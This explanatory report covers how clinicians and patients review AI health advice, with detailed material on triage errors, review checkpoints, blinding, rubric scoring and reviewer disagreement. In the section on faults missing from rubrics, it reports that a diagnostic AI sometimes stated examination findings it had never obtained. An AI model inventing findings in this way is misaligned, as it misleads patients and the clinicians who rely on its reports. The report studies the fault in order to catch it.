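# How human reviewers check AI health advice and predictions before patients see them

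## What is reviewed before patients see it, and who reviews it?

Patients now get health advice from several kinds of AI tool. A symptom checker tells them how soon to see a doctor, a chatbot explains a blood test, and an intake assistant takes their history before an appointment. Most of the newer tools run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which one in four US adults use AI for health advice. A patient-facing output is any prediction, explanation or advice that reaches a patient from one of these tools.

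An AI output can be fluent but wrong, and the person reading it often cannot tell. Developers and hospitals therefore ask people to review and score outputs. These reviewers are mostly clinicians, but sometimes trained non-clinicians or patients. They use a rubric, which is a written list of the qualities to score.

### An intake tool and its four triage levels

A 36-year-old man with asthma opens an intake tool on his phone. He types that he is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The tool returns a triage level, meaning the urgency of the care it recommends, and a few sentences of explanation. On a four-level scale the choices are:

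- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: arrange a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks
- C: get to a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The right answer for this man is D. The case and the scale come from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 15 of 16 runs of this case, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than D, with explanations such as "not clearly life-threatening right now".

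Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote vignettes (written patient cases) for 30 scenarios, with two versions of each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory values. They collected 960 answers by running all 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, remarks from friends about how serious the symptoms were, and obstacles to getting care.

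In this study, three physicians set the reference standard, which defines the correct answers. Each independently assigned a level to every vignette, using clinical guidelines and their own expertise. They gave a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the rest, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, because a sensible doctor could choose either.

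Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference standard, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it. Among the vignettes with a single correct level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (52%) and over-triaged cases that needed only monitoring at home in 83 of 128 answers (65%). All 64 emergency answers came from two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma alone produced 28 of the 33 errors. When the team added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, they found no under-triage in 128 answers. The tool's weakness was therefore in emergencies that become obvious only as they get worse, and the 52% rate does not apply to emergencies in general.

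Researchers report the two errors separately because their consequences differ. Under-triage can delay treatment that would have saved a life, while over-triage mostly leads to unnecessary visits. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and an under-triage rate alone isn't enough, because a tool that sent everybody to the emergency department would have a rate of zero. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. These rates depend partly on definitions, and the review notes that the 2% may reflect a stricter definition tied to harm. Rates also vary by model. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged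 11 of the same 50.

The explanation can also contain faulty reasoning. In the version of the asthma case that included test results, ChatGPT Health's explanation identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but then discounted it, partly because the man could still speak in full sentences. A reviewer who scores only the triage level will record the error but miss its cause, and the explanation may still get a good mark from someone scoring only clarity.

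### Three points at which people can check

People can rate a sample of a tool's outputs before release, approve each output before it goes to the patient, or audit outputs that patients have already received. Each check catches problems that the others miss.

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release check of a symptom tool from the health-technology company Verily. The team froze one version of the tool and generated 800 synthetic patients from a published telephone triage manual. For each case, a patient simulator held a full conversation with the tool. The team also assigned five physicians to each case, who judged what level of care was appropriate without seeing the tool's recommendation. After the team removed duplicates and two patients under 18, 772 cases remained.

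Verily's tool has three levels (immediate care, non-urgent follow-up and self-care), while the asthma example has four. It under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and 56 of 305 non-urgent ones (18.4%), exceeding the limits of 5% and 15% that the team had set in advance. It over-triaged 40 of 364 cases (11.0%), within the limit of 30%. In cases where the tool had not recommended immediate care, the same physicians agreed with 93.9% of its advice on when to seek help if symptoms got worse. Reviewing only that advice would not have shown how often the tool under-triaged.

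The Verily check revealed the direction and rough size of an error without any patient having to receive bad advice. The team could also choose the mix of cases, and made about half of them urgent so that there would be enough emergencies to count errors in. But real patients leave things out, use unexpected words and change their account halfway through more than a simulator working from a prepared case does. The tool also received a fuller medical history than many real users could supply. The result applies only to the frozen version, and a sample of a few hundred cases may miss rare errors.

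Having a reviewer approve each output protects the individual patient. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe g-AMIE, an experimental intake system from Google. It takes a patient's history without giving any individual diagnosis or advice, then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician edits the draft and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated consultations with patient actors, the overseeing physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, 93.3% of the time.

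Independent physicians who reviewed the same files were less satisfied, rating the overseeing physician's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases. They most often complained that the physician had not edited the notes appropriately. The edits did not improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of cases, including 21.7% in which they lowered it. This may be partly because the drafts were already good, since g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases. Still, a physician's signature on a draft does not show that the physician would have caught a mistake.

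Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and the researchers made 12 of the last 40 wrong on purpose, so the size of the drop does not carry over directly to a clinic.

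Human review still removes errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. For example, the message to the man with asthma would not look wrong if it left out the line telling him to call an ambulance should he struggle to speak.

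Approval also takes clinicians' time. Overseeing g-AMIE still took about 60% of the physician time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live trials of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. Clinicians could hardly approve every answer from a consumer tool that responds to millions of people at once.

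Physicians can also watch the conversation as it happens. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a physician follow each of 100 patients' chats with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, by screen sharing. The physicians could stop a chat under four criteria, such as potential for clinical harm, but never did. They spoke to the patient on three occasions: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

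An audit after release examines what real people typed and the responses they received. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 visit notes over two months and rated 356 of them (4.7%) for wrong inclusions, omissions, invented content and bias. They scored each error's potential to harm the patient from 0 to 5. Those notes were for clinicians, but the design would suit triage advice just as well. Audits can catch unusual inputs that no vignette writer thought of and errors introduced by software updates, but they come too late for patients who have already followed the advice.

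An audit can also miss problems because of how it samples conversations. Tan and colleagues randomised users of Google's health app to a visit-preparation assistant or a plainer chatbot, and clinicians rated 272 of the real conversations afterwards. The sample came only from the 500 of 866 conversations that patients had completed, so no clinician reviewed the other 366, including any problems that made patients give up.

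From here on, this report mainly covers rating a sample before release, which is the only one of the three checks that can stop a bad tool before anyone relies on it.

### Who the reviewers are

The choice of reviewer depends on what is being judged. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted reviewers to judge urgency, so they recruited board-certified physicians in emergency or internal medicine with at least eight years of practice. For patient information on heart failure, *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* used three cardiologists, who could judge the accuracy of the details, and three students. Tan and colleagues chose primary care physicians, who were well suited to reviewing a tool for patients preparing for visits ranging from wellness exams to specialist appointments.

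Nurses often see how a patient has understood an answer. In the interviews for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, nurses described reviewing AI conversations with patients, correcting replies that did not fit the clinical situation and adding what was missing, which made extra work for them. Trained annotators who are not fully qualified clinicians can handle a narrow, clearly defined question. For g-AMIE, medical students labelled earlier dialogues for individual medical advice, and Google used the labels to tune the component that screens each reply for such advice.

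Only patients can report whether they understood an answer. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated answers from 1 to 7 for satisfaction, comprehensibility, trust and reassurance. None of these ratings measures medical correctness, and an incorrect answer can be reassuring. For example, the man with asthma might well be reassured to read that his attack is not clearly life-threatening.

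Tan and colleagues compared clinicians' and patients' ratings of conversations with a structured assistant and a plainer chatbot. Clinicians scored safety, appropriateness, completeness and fit with the patient's situation, while patients scored how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt. Both groups preferred the structured assistant. Yet their scores for individual conversations showed no significant correlation, so a high clinician rating did not reliably mean that the patient felt ready, and neither group's ratings can replace the other's. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two groups capture different dimensions of quality. The clinicians' high safety scores for nearly every conversation may also partly explain the result, because scores that hardly vary cannot correlate with much.

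### Blinding and calibration

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote an answer may rate it lower or higher for that reason, so researchers hide the source. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses than the physicians did, which could reveal the source, so Brodeur and colleagues cut both lists to the same length. They also used a language model to rewrite all management plans in one template, and checked 270 of the outputs by hand for changes in meaning. Some physicians served as both live supervisors and raters, but none rated a case they had supervised. When the team asked raters to guess the source of each output, they were right 59% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 69%), which is not clearly better than chance.

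Blinding does not always work this well. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals correctly identified 73% of GPT's messages to patients. They correctly identified only half of the doctors' messages, though, so the 73% is probably due in part to a tendency to guess that messages were written by a machine.

Reviewers who set a reference standard must not see the tool's answer at all. In the Verily study, physicians first listed possible conditions without seeing the tool's list, and the two lists shared at least one condition in 76% of comparisons. When the physicians later saw the tool's list and judged whether it included at least one appropriate condition, a majority said yes in 376 of 377 cases. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because software did the matching in the first and a condition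 missing from the physician's list can still be reasonable. But agreeing with a plausible list is clearly easier than arriving at it independently, and Patwardhan and colleagues treat the higher figure only as supporting evidence.

Calibration trains reviewers to apply the rubric in the same way before their scores count. Usually, everyone rates the same practice examples, and the results are then compared with the instructions. Verily's physicians received written instructions, an introduction to the rating software and a practice run, and the team then checked whether their answers followed the instructions. Calibration reduces differences between reviewers but does not eliminate them. When Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the tool's error rates separately for each reviewer, urgent under-triage ranged from 0% to 16% and non-urgent under-triage from 0% to 41%. If only one physician had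 judged the tool, its measured safety could have varied widely depending on who that physician was.

### What 71 studies did

Yang, Ko and Woo's scoping review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (August 2026), gives the broadest picture of ordinary practice. They screened 2,525 records and kept 71 studies in which people rated language models' health answers. Of these, 45 concerned information for patients and the public, and 26 concerned support for clinicians. They use "reliability" to mean whether the answers deserve trust, not whether reviewers agree. The studies used many different names for what they rated, and Yang and colleagues sorted these into six qualities. The counts below come from the studies they list under each quality.

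| Quality | What reviewers look for | Studies, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts, agreement with guidelines, current knowledge, sound sources | 56 |
| Relevance | An answer to the actual question that fits the person and that they can act on | 38 |
| Completeness | All essential points, in enough detail | 37 |
| Clarity | Wording that the intended reader understands, in a logical order | 27 |
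| Safety | Potential to harm or confuse, proper warnings | 18 |
| Consistency | The same answer when asked again, no contradictions within it | 13 |

The studies rated safety less often than most other qualities. Only 12 rated an answer's potential for harm, and only one rated whether it gave suitable warnings, which are central to a triage tool's purpose. Studies of information for the public rated harm more often (10 of 45) than studies of clinical support did (2 of 26).

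In 47 of the 71 studies, five or fewer people did the rating, and in 22 of those, only one or two did. In 51 studies, all the reviewers were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine studies included both clinicians and others, such as patients, students or researchers, and all nine were studies of information for the public. Yang and colleagues also found reviewers judging qualities outside their expertise, such as when clinicians scored how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would seem to a patient.

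Twenty-four studies scored on a five-point scale, and 23 used a rubric the researchers wrote themselves. Another 14 combined methods, and only two relied on a validated instrument alone. Studies also used the same word to mean different things. "Usefulness" covered relevance in some and completeness or clarity in others. Five studies did not define the qualities they scored.

Researchers most often named subjectivity as a limitation of their studies. They also reported too few reviewers, overly narrow panels, a lack of standard measures, and a limited range of questions and settings. Some reported that reviewers interpreted the same criterion differently, struggled to tell neighbouring points on the scale apart, or received too little training. Yang and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and 70 of the 71 tested some version of ChatGPT from July 2025 or earlier, so their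 review shows how people rate these tools but provides little evidence of how good current ones are.

Panel size can also mislead, because reviewers may not all read every output. Tan and colleagues had three clinicians but gave each conversation to only one of them. Brodeur and colleagues had eight physicians, with three rating each case, and used the median rating. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned five reviewers to each case from a pool of 11, later 13, and used the most common answer. When only one clinician reads each conversation, random assignment keeps a harsh clinician from lowering one version of the tool's scores more than another's, but nobody can tell whether a low score for a particular conversation is due to the conversation or the reader.

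## How does a rubric turn "helpful" and "safe" into a score?

"Helpful" is too broad for two reviewers to score alike, since one may look for correct facts and the other for a kind tone. The rubric's writer must decide which parts of an answer count, how reviewers mark each part and how to combine the marks. Each decision can change which of two answers scores higher.

Researchers have mostly asked reviewers to score answers on each of several broad qualities. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and sorted what people rated into 17 dimensions, from accuracy and relevance to empathy and bias. They grouped these under five principles whose initials spell QUEST: quality of information, understanding, expression, safety and trust. Reviewers scored most dimensions on an ordered (Likert) scale,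 usually from 1 to 5. QUEST gave researchers a shared vocabulary, but it does not establish what a 3 for accuracy means or whether a 5 for empathy can make up for a 1 for harm.

### The parts of a helpful answer

A helpful triage answer is accurate, complete and clear. The tool should also ask for important facts that the patient left out and recommend care at the right urgency. These last two are easy to overlook because a finished answer doesn't show what the tool failed to ask, and an answer can read well even if it recommends the wrong urgency.

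Language models' drafts often leave out questions that a clinician would ask. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies to patients' messages with drafts from language models. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small open models, given no special instructions, asked in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians did so in 34% of replies. A language model sorted the replies by theme, so the percentages are estimates, but the gap is far too wide for sorting errors to explain.

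*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives urgency a separate score. The benchmark, from Amazon's health AI team, tests AI agents that talk to a simulated patient and can book appointments or request prescriptions. It has 102 criteria under six headings: clinical safety, triage quality, workflow accuracy, task completion, clinical helpfulness and conversational quality. Triage quality covers asking targeted questions before acting, matching symptoms to possible conditions and recommending a level of care. Ten models were tested on the same 1,200 scenarios. Depending on the model, 93% to 100% of conversations passed on task completion, but only 32% to 88% passed on triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 97% of the time on helpfulness and 36% of the time on triage. Two language models scored the conversations, and eight clinicians checked a sample of 75. The clinicians' scores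 were within one point of the models' scores in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the heading.

The low triage scores came partly from a conflict between being helpful and being safe. Agents often carried out an administrative request without first asking about symptoms. If the man with asthma asks for an appointment next week and gets one, the agent has done what he wanted but left him at home during an emergency. Sometimes the safe response is to refuse, as when GPT-5.5 declined a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, for a patient with asthma. But caution can also be unhelpful. Some of the clinicians who spoke to Seegmiller and colleagues thought that telling patients what to do if they got worse burdened them more than it helped.

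Rubrics define "safe" differently. The one in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) counts only harmful statements under safety and covers omissions under other headings. In *LONGQAEVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers whether the answer communicates risks and contraindications, so their safety rating depends largely on what the answer leaves out. An answer that contains nothing harmful but never mentions when to call an ambulance could get full marks for safety under the first rubric and low marks under the second.

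### Two answers and five ways to score them

Suppose that two tools answer the man with asthma, who needs to go to the emergency department now. The first gives him five sentences:

- You are having an asthma attack.
- You can still speak in full sentences, so it does not look life-threatening.
- See a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours.
- Use your rescue inhaler as prescribed and keep it with you.
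- Call an ambulance if you become too breathless to speak.

The second gives him two: "You are having an asthma attack. Go to the emergency department now."

On a 1-to-5 scale, a reviewer might give the long answer 3 for accuracy, 4 for completeness, 5 for clarity and 2 for safety, an average of 3.5. The short answer might get 5, 2, 5 and 4, an average of 4. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) used this kind of scale to rate psychiatry answers on six qualities: accuracy, clarity, completeness, nuance, safety and whether the answer made an appropriate referral. The format is quick and works for any question. But another reviewer could give the long answer a 1 or a 3 for safety, and the scale alone would not show who was right.

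With yes/no criteria, reviewers answer questions instead of rating by degree. Does the answer name the problem, recommend the right level of care, explain how to use the inhaler, state when to call an ambulance, and use plain words? The long answer gets four out of five and the short one gets three, so the more dangerous answer scores higher. A badly chosen question makes this worse. The psychiatry study also coded whether each answer contained a phrase such as "talk to your doctor". The long answer would pass that test even though it tells the man to see a doctor a day or two too late.

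Criteria written for a single case can carry different numbers of points. A physician might give 8 points for sending this patient to the emergency department and 4 each for naming the asthma attack, explaining the inhaler and stating when to call an ambulance. Some rubrics also subtract points for errors. In *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, the score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available, and kept between 0 and 1. If false reassurance in an emergency carried a 6-point penalty, the long answer would drop from 12 points to 6 out of 20, a score of 0.3. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, also relies mostly on criteria that physicians wrote for one conversation.

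In a side-by-side comparison, the reviewer sees both answers and picks one. Here, the short answer should win if the reviewer puts urgency first. Reviewers can also choose separately for each quality, with ties allowed, as clinicians did in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026). Comparing answers spares reviewers from deciding what a 3 means, but the result is only relative. If both answers had told the man to wait two days, one would still have won. Experts also sometimes find the choice hard. Outside medicine, in *JudgmentBench* (2026), two expert judgments matched (both for the better output or both for the worse one) 55.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

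The last format measures how much a clinician would have to change the text. Seegmiller and colleagues start from a reply that a clinician has written to the same message, and a language model looks for matching content in the draft. Unmatched content in the draft counts as a deletion, and anything in the clinician's reply that the draft lacks counts as an addition. The score combines the share of the draft that the clinician could keep (precision, P) with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers (recall, R):

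score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose the clinician's reply to the man has four sentences, one for each criterion in the points rubric. Three of the long answer's five sentences match the reply, so P is 3/5 and R is 3/4. Both of the short answer's sentences match, so P is 2/2 and R is 2/4. Both answers score 0.67. A clinician would rewrite the long answer's sentence advising him to see a doctor in 24 to 48 hours, but the score gives that sentence no more weight than the one about the inhaler.

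| Format | Long answer (doctor in 24 to 48 hours) | Short answer (emergency department now) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-to-5 scale, average of four qualities | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Five yes/no criteria | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Points for this case | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Points with a penalty for false reassurance | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Side by side | loses | wins |
| Editing score | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Real drafts do much worse on the editing score. Seegmiller and colleagues had 146,000 exchanges from a US hospital's patient portal, and tested commercial models on 100 partly synthetic messages that they could share publicly. The best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing the themes of a good reply, scored 0.26, and the best small model they trained themselves scored 0.25. They interpret these scores to mean that a clinician would make 25% to 26% fewer edits than when writing from scratch.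 But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, on 40 of the messages, the score was only 0.24. A low score may therefore mean only that this particular clinician would have written the reply differently. The reduction in edits is a prediction about workload, since no clinician edited anything in the experiment, and it gives little information about safety.

### Why some criteria must be passed

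The two answers tie at 12 points even though the physician who wrote the rubric tried to put urgency first by making the hospital criterion worth twice as much as any other. The long answer loses 8 points for not sending the man to hospital, and the short answer loses 8 for missing two minor criteria. Someone reading only the totals would judge them equally good, but the long answer leaves the man at home during an asthma attack that could kill him, while the short one leaves him without advice about his inhaler on the way to hospital.

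Raising the weight of the emergency criterion helps only to a limited extent. The three minor criteria are worth 12 points together, so an answer that fails only on urgency always scores 12 points. To rank it below every answer that gets the urgency right, the physician would have to give the emergency criterion more weight than the other three combined. At 13 points, the long answer would still score 12 of 25, or 48%. In a rubric with fifteen criteria, a weight that large would leave the other fourteen with little effect on the percentage.

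*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) turns this into a check for draft rubrics by calculating what share of the score an answer keeps if it fails the essential requirement but meets all the others. For the asthma rubric, that share is 60%. Small changes to the weights make little difference. The check-up rubric mentioned earlier, from *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, gives numerical accuracy and medical safety 1.25 times the weight of its other parts. Equal weights would have widened the gap between the systems only from 0.103 to 0.109 on a scale that goes up to 2.

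Some criteria therefore have to be passed whatever the total is. Rubric writers have done this in several ways:

- In *GAPS*, any critical error sets the whole score to zero.
- *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) averages three scores unless the one for safety is at or below a set threshold, in which case the safety score replaces the average. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 would become 1 instead of 3.7.
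- In PatientAgentBench, listed failures such as missing emergency symptoms force a score of 1, but only under the heading concerned.
- The check-up rubric keeps a separate record of critical failures.

The PatientAgentBench rule does not prevent an unsafe conversation from getting a high overall score. Clinical safety has a weight of 2.0 out of a total of 8.3, so a conversation with the lowest possible mark for safety and 5 for everything else still averages 4.04 out of 5. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe the total as a way of ranking agents, write that it "is not a safety gate", and advise readers to inspect each heading separately.

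Setting the score to zero works for a single answer, but averaging across a whole test can hide the failures. A tool that scored 100% on 95 cases and zero on five emergencies would average 95%. Recording the number of failed must-pass criteria separately keeps those failures visible however high the average is. It also distinguishes an answer with one disqualifying error from an answer that is nonsense throughout, when both would otherwise score zero.

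The list of must-pass criteria should be short, and each should name something a reviewer can find in the text. "Tells the patient to go to the emergency department now" meets that standard, but "Is safe" does not, and reviewers applying it would often disagree about the same answer.

### Broad ratings against narrow criteria

Bologna and colleagues measured how often that happens, using a method they first called LongQAEval and later CQA-Eval. They took 100 questions that real patients had typed into a health app and collected answers to each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians from a pool of six rated each answer on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences. The researchers then merged the five points into three because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" had mostly added noise.

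They reported agreement as a kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Safety (communicates risks) | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A reviewer can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but whether a sentence is relevant often depends on the sentences around it. Part of the gain in agreement on correctness probably arose because nearly every sentence was correct, which left the physicians little to disagree about. Agreement on safety stayed low either way, and it fell back to 0.27 when the researchers merged the sentence ratings into a single yes or no for each answer. They suggest this is because a missing warning is hard to notice, and they propose trying a checklist of the risks for each case, which might help.

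Rating each sentence separately also removed a bias towards longer answers. When reviewers rated whole answers, the physicians' scored 0.78 for correctness, against 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's, apparently because the physicians' answers were shorter. When reviewers rated each sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99.

Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. Rating three sentences instead of six cut the time to about the level of whole-answer rating, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with the full set. That shortcut is reasonable for estimating a tool's average accuracy, but it would be a poor way to check a must-pass criterion. If only one sentence in an eight-sentence answer states how soon to seek care, a reviewer who sees three sentences at random has a 5 in 8 chance of missing it.

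Rubrics can also use narrow criteria written for each case. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared such criteria with general ratings in a test of AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients over live video. Ten junior doctors played patients in 120 consultations covering 20 cases. Each consultation was with the system, a version of it without its planning component, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, or a primary care physician. Afterward, the actor filled in a general rubric with 1-to-5 ratings and a case-specific rubric with items scored 0, 1 or 2. For a shoulder injury, one item was whether the AI or physician guided the patient through a particular arm test.

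Two different actors played each of ten cases, so the researchers could check whether the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime ranked in the same order both times. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.915 for the total score on the case rubrics and ranged from 0.545 to 0.878 for its separate parts. For the general ratings, it ranged from 0.862 for taking a family history down to 0.144 for explaining things clearly and −0.063 for addressing the patient's concerns.

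This supports narrow criteria, with some reservations. The two actors scored separate consultations, so a low tau may mean that the system behaved differently the second time. They also knew when they were talking to a human physician, which would make it easier to rank the physicians first both times. The most consistent general ratings, for family history and past medical history, cover things a doctor either asked about or didn't. Agreement seems to depend on whether the reviewer can point to the thing being scored, and a general rubric can include items like that too.

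Triage was the least stable part of the case rubrics, at 0.545. In the team's published example, triage is only one of 14 items, so a single mark can change the order of the three. The team called some items "non-negotiable", including recommending urgent evaluation when the case needs it, but then added up all the points, so a consultation that got everything right except triage would still score 26 out of 28.

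Results from studies of human trainees are more mixed. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the case-specific checklist was the least reliable of three formats. Its scores did not correlate significantly with those on a written knowledge test, while scores on a global performance scale did, though weakly (0.27). *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, which tested 45 physicians' heart-ultrasound skills, found the checklist more reliable and the global rating quicker. That checklist used five-point items, which its designers think helped because graded items tend to be more reliable than yes/no ones. So splitting a judgment into small items doesn't guarantee consistent scores, and scoring each one only yes or no can lose useful information.

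### Faults that nobody listed

A narrow rubric can be consistent because everyone is applying one person's opinion. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, with two working separately on each case. The outputs were notes for clinicians, not advice for patients, and the company that makes the note-writing tool paid for the work. Each rubric took about 18 minutes to write and counted as valid only if it reliably scored its writer's favorite note above their least favorite. When a language model applied the same rubric twice to the same note, the scores were usually identical. But when the model ranked ten notes with each clinician's rubric, the median rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was only 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the version of the tool. Ignoring ties, this means the two rubrics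 put about 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order. The lower values came from the later versions, whose notes were mostly good and therefore hard to rank.

The more serious objection is that a reviewer with a checklist may miss errors it doesn't cover. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health would have earned full marks on a criterion such as "identifies the raised carbon dioxide", even though it went on to discount the finding.

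Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues found a fault of this kind only when clinicians reviewed the recordings. AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings it had never obtained, apparently because they fitted its working diagnosis. In a pancreatitis case, it inferred a type of abdominal tenderness without asking the questions needed to confirm it. The researchers had not anticipated this when they wrote their rubrics, and they now recommend screening for it explicitly.

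General ratings did not solve the problem either. On the general rubric, the system came fairly close to the physicians for the quality of its management plans (82% against 90%). On the case rubrics, the gap was wider in checking for danger signs (67% against 87%). In the depression case, the system did not properly screen for self-harm, and this failure could affect the score only because someone had written that item into the rubric.

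A rubric therefore needs an open question at the end, such as "Could anything else in this answer harm the patient?", with space for the reviewer to explain. Reviewers will agree less on that question than on the listed criteria, so when one answers "yes", it is better to have a second clinician read the answer than to deduct points. If the second clinician confirms the fault, the team can add a criterion for it and recheck the answers that have already passed.

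## How are the spread of ratings and disagreement between reviewers measured?

The reviewers' scores form a grid with a row for each output and a column for each reviewer. The scores vary because some outputs are better than others and because reviewers disagree about the same output. A mean and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean) do not separate these two causes.

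Suppose two reviewers score four answers from each of two tools on a 1-to-5 scale.

| | Tool X, reviewer 1 | Tool X, reviewer 2 | Tool Y, reviewer 1 | Tool Y, reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Answer 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Each tool gets four 5s and four 3s, so both have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewers agree on every answer from tool X, so all the spread is between answers, and the team knows that answers 3 and 4 need work. With tool Y, all the spread comes from disagreement between reviewers. Every answer averages 4, and the team can't tell which ones are good until it finds out why the reviewers differ.

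### What an average hides

Averages can also hide a few dangerous answers on a 1-to-5 scale. A tool with 80 safety scores of 5 and 20 scores of 4 has the same mean (4.80) and the same median, or middle score (5), as a tool with 95 scores of 5 and five scores of 1. The standard deviation is larger for the second tool (0.87 against 0.40), but few readers would guess from it that five answers in a hundred got the lowest mark.

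In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots the same 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease, and five clinicians rated all 252 answers. The chatbots' median accuracy scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 5. Yet at least three of the five clinicians judged 30 answers (11.9%) potentially unsafe, including 3 of the 42 from ChatGPT, which had the highest median. One answer from another chatbot, Doubao, set daily fluid limits as low as 600 to 800 ml without accounting for the patient's urine output or heart failure.

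Averaging ratings across reviewers can hide one reviewer's concern about an answer. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) had three neurosurgeons use a 1-to-4 scale to rate 90 answers to questions patients ask after spinal fusion surgery. The researchers also counted the answers that at least one surgeon rated 2 or lower for accuracy or safety. There were two, both from Gemini and both rated low by the same surgeon. One was about when a patient may shower and the other about discharge from the wound.

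On both questions, all three chatbots had an average safety score of 3.00. ChatGPT and Claude each received three scores of 3, while Gemini received a 2, a 3 and a 4. The averages alone make the answers look equally safe, although one surgeon thought Gemini's safety information was incomplete.

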